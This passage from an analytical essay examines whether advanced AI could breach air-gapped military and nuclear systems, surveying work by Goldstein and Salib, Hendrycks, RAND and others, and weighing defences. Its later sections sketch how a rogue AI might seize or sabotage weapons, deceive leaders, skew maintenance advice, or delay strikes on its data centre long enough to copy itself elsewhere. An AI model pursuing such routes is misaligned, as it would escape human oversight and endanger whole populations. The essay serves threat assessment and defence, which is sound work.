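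The reply is strongest for small, fixed machines that let an outsider control almost nothing, and much weaker for the planning computer, which runs ordinary software and has to open complicated files. An unforeseen attack there might well meet the third condition. It would help less with the first two, because an undiscovered flaw in the mapping software is useless until somebody brings in a file that triggers it.

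There may also be an unforeseen way across the air gap itself, and no list of known channels can rule it out. But that does not show how likely such a channel is or how much data it could carry. Treating it as nearly certain would make every defence look worthless, including those that have worked so far.

### What the main writers assume

Several prominent writers seem to disagree more than they do about whether advanced AI could overcome military defences, partly because they have different attackers and goals in mind.

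Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumes that superintelligent AI would advance military technology very quickly. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), he claims that a state that built such an AI before its rivals could use sensors to find an enemy's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them. Because the drones would travel across borders and oceans to attack the weapons physically, his claim could be true even if nobody could hack them through an air gap.

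Goldstein and Salib doubt that this would be easy. They note that submarines are scattered across a vast ocean, and that physics limits how far usable engine noise travels through seawater. They also say that nuclear weapons aren't networked and so "cannot be directly hacked". The lack of a connection is a good reason to expect network attacks to fail, but suppliers and maintenance crews can still reach the weapons. Goldstein and Salib also allow that an AI might hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

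They expect governments that feel threatened to authorize more people to launch, or to build systems that launch automatically if they stop receiving a regular coded signal. Either change would make an arsenal harder to disable, but with an automatic system, as under North Korea's 2022 law, blocking a signal could cause a launch.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers rival states, terrorists and AI that has escaped human control, which roughly match the three attackers used here. Its argument about advanced weapons mostly concerns states. It assumes that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation, and it separates possible results that would leave nuclear deterrence intact from those that might end it. The first group includes an AI cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. The second includes sensors that reveal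 submarines, near-perfect missile defence, elaborate deception and "unknown unknowns". Hacking into nuclear weapons could come only under the last two, so the paper gives little direct support to the claim that an AI could do it.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, also have in mind a state that wants to launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. It would have to find or disable nearly every enemy weapon at the same moment, because a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that hacking was the most plausible way for AI to affect an enemy's NC3, but he said that states defend these networks better than almost any others, that an intruder who stays inside risks discovery, and that the malware can't be tested on the real target. He thought a cyberattack might at least delay the enemy's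 response.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy conclude that nuclear deterrence will probably survive. To defeat deterrence, an AI would have to leave the enemy unable to retaliate. The strong form of the claim requires much less, only one chosen effect such as disabling one radar on one night. The third difficulty they raise applies to the radar too, because an attacker can seldom rehearse on the enemy's own equipment.

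The technology journalist Timothy Lee, writing about an AI acting alone, assumes that intelligence isn't enough to take over the world without workers, infrastructure and natural resources, none of which a rogue AI would have at the start. He therefore thinks people should concentrate on keeping AI out of control of weapons and other key infrastructure. His argument explains why an AI with only digital access would struggle to meet the first two conditions. It applies less well to an AI that a state is helping, or to one that people have already installed on a classified network.

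RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AI could kill every human being. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's finding that there was "no plausible way" for AI to do this with nuclear weapons. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that some people would most likely survive even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The finding therefore doesn't show that AI couldn't get hold of the weapons.

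The study does discuss access. According to The Sociable, it describes three ways AI could lead to nuclear use: a government could put AI into the chain of decision, an AI could deceive the people in that chain, or an AI could take control without permission. The team thought an AI taking control would most likely do so through computer connections, and it tied this danger to a future with weak nuclear safeguards. This is compatible with the evidence about codes and crews, but the finding about extinction adds nothing to that evidence.

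### Attack and defence with the same tools

Defenders will have advanced AI too. Winter-Levy called whether it will help cyberattackers or defenders more "a big open question", with strong arguments on both sides. The answer may also be different for weapons than for websites and phones.

If a weapon has 100 serious flaws and its owners use an AI model to find and fix 95 of them, an attacker needs only one of the remaining five. An attacker with the same model might have only a 5 per cent chance of finding each, because the model has already missed them once. The chance of finding at least one would then be about 23 per cent. A better model with a 50 per cent chance of finding each would raise this to 97 per cent. Defenders who have fixed nearly every flaw can therefore still do badly against an attacker whose model is a little better than theirs, even if they would do well against one with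 the same model.

This calculation assumes that the owners install the fixes. Weapons programmes can take months to test each patch, so an attacker who got the same model on the same day might exploit a flaw long before the owners repaired it. Defenders whose weapons change slowly would benefit more from getting a new model several months before anyone else.

Owners can avoid much of this race by changing a weapon's design. A compartment like those in the Little Bird helicopter confines malicious code even if nobody knows which flaw let it in. AI could also make formal verification much cheaper by writing the proofs. The proof checker would catch any errors in the proofs, so owners could use an AI they don't trust, although people would still have to check the specification. Attackers have no equivalent way to guarantee that an attack will work on a computer they have never seen.

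AI can also watch for intruders. A program that notices odd behaviour might help when a weapon has no human operator or the operator is busy. But the program has to read data that an attacker may have written, and it needs updates as attacks change, so it is harder to protect than a simple fixed device. Its owners should probably let it raise an alarm but not change anything else.

Some useful defences require no AI. Lalwani noted that countries could hide missile launchers from advanced AI by covering roads with netting or building decoys. The air base could similarly block USB ports, confirm orders by telephone and use paper charts. A poorer country can use these defences against a richer one that has better AI.

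The speed of change may matter more than which side AI eventually favours. Winter-Levy said that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. The advantage was never large enough for a first strike, and it ended when the Soviets adapted. A sudden jump in AI could create a similar temporary advantage, and many old American weapons would still be in service at the time because new ones take more than a decade to arrive. Lalwani said that very fast progress "could really change the calculus" of nuclear deterrence, but that nobody knew whether it would happen.

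### Whether an AI would need weapons systems

An AI seeking power might find easier ways to get it than taking over weapons, which is what people who worry about AI acting alone often assume it would want to do. It could instead earn money, influence politicians, or control services that people depend on, and nearly all the computers it would need for this are connected to networks.

Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and a way to keep going without people to maintain it. Launching nuclear weapons was only one example of such control. The team considered engineered diseases a more plausible route to extinction, although an AI would still have to infect communities that had isolated themselves. An AI could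 therefore still be extremely dangerous even if it failed to get into any air-gapped weapon.

In October 2025 RAND published a report on an exercise in which an AI controlled robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. The exercise assumed this control, so it isn't evidence that an AI could get it. But many of these systems are easier to reach than a missile, and a government without electricity or clean water might have to negotiate even if all its weapons worked.

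Lee has argued that even an AI with a trillion dollars would struggle to build an army in secret. Large factories need permits, workers would wonder what they were making, and governments would notice the deliveries. If he is right, an AI would have a reason to try taking over an existing army's weapons, since that would be much easier. It would still mostly need people to fuel, arm and repair the weapons, and those people might refuse once they realised an AI was giving the orders.

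Governments might also voluntarily give an AI some control, though they are unlikely to let it make nuclear launch decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that a democratic leader who proposed this would soon lose power, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up important decisions. Governments may be more willing to let AI manage maintenance, supplies or intelligence reports. An AI with one of those jobs could affect a weapon without breaking into it, for example by recommending the wrong missiles for repair.

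A more capable AI might also influence the people who control the weapons. Advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative were concerned that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough to keep nuclear weapons safe, because AI can make the information people rely on less trustworthy (NTI, 2025). An AI that deceived a president through news reports, forged messages or a trusted adviser's software wouldn't need to break into a military network, but it would have little control over what the president did next.

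An AI acting alone might have a stronger reason to stop weapons from firing than to fire them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects, if necessary by attacking data centres with physical weapons. Even a short delay might give an AI running in one of those data centres time to copy itself elsewhere. Delaying an attack takes less access than launching one. But the attackers could send another aircraft, or ask the local power company to cut the electricity.
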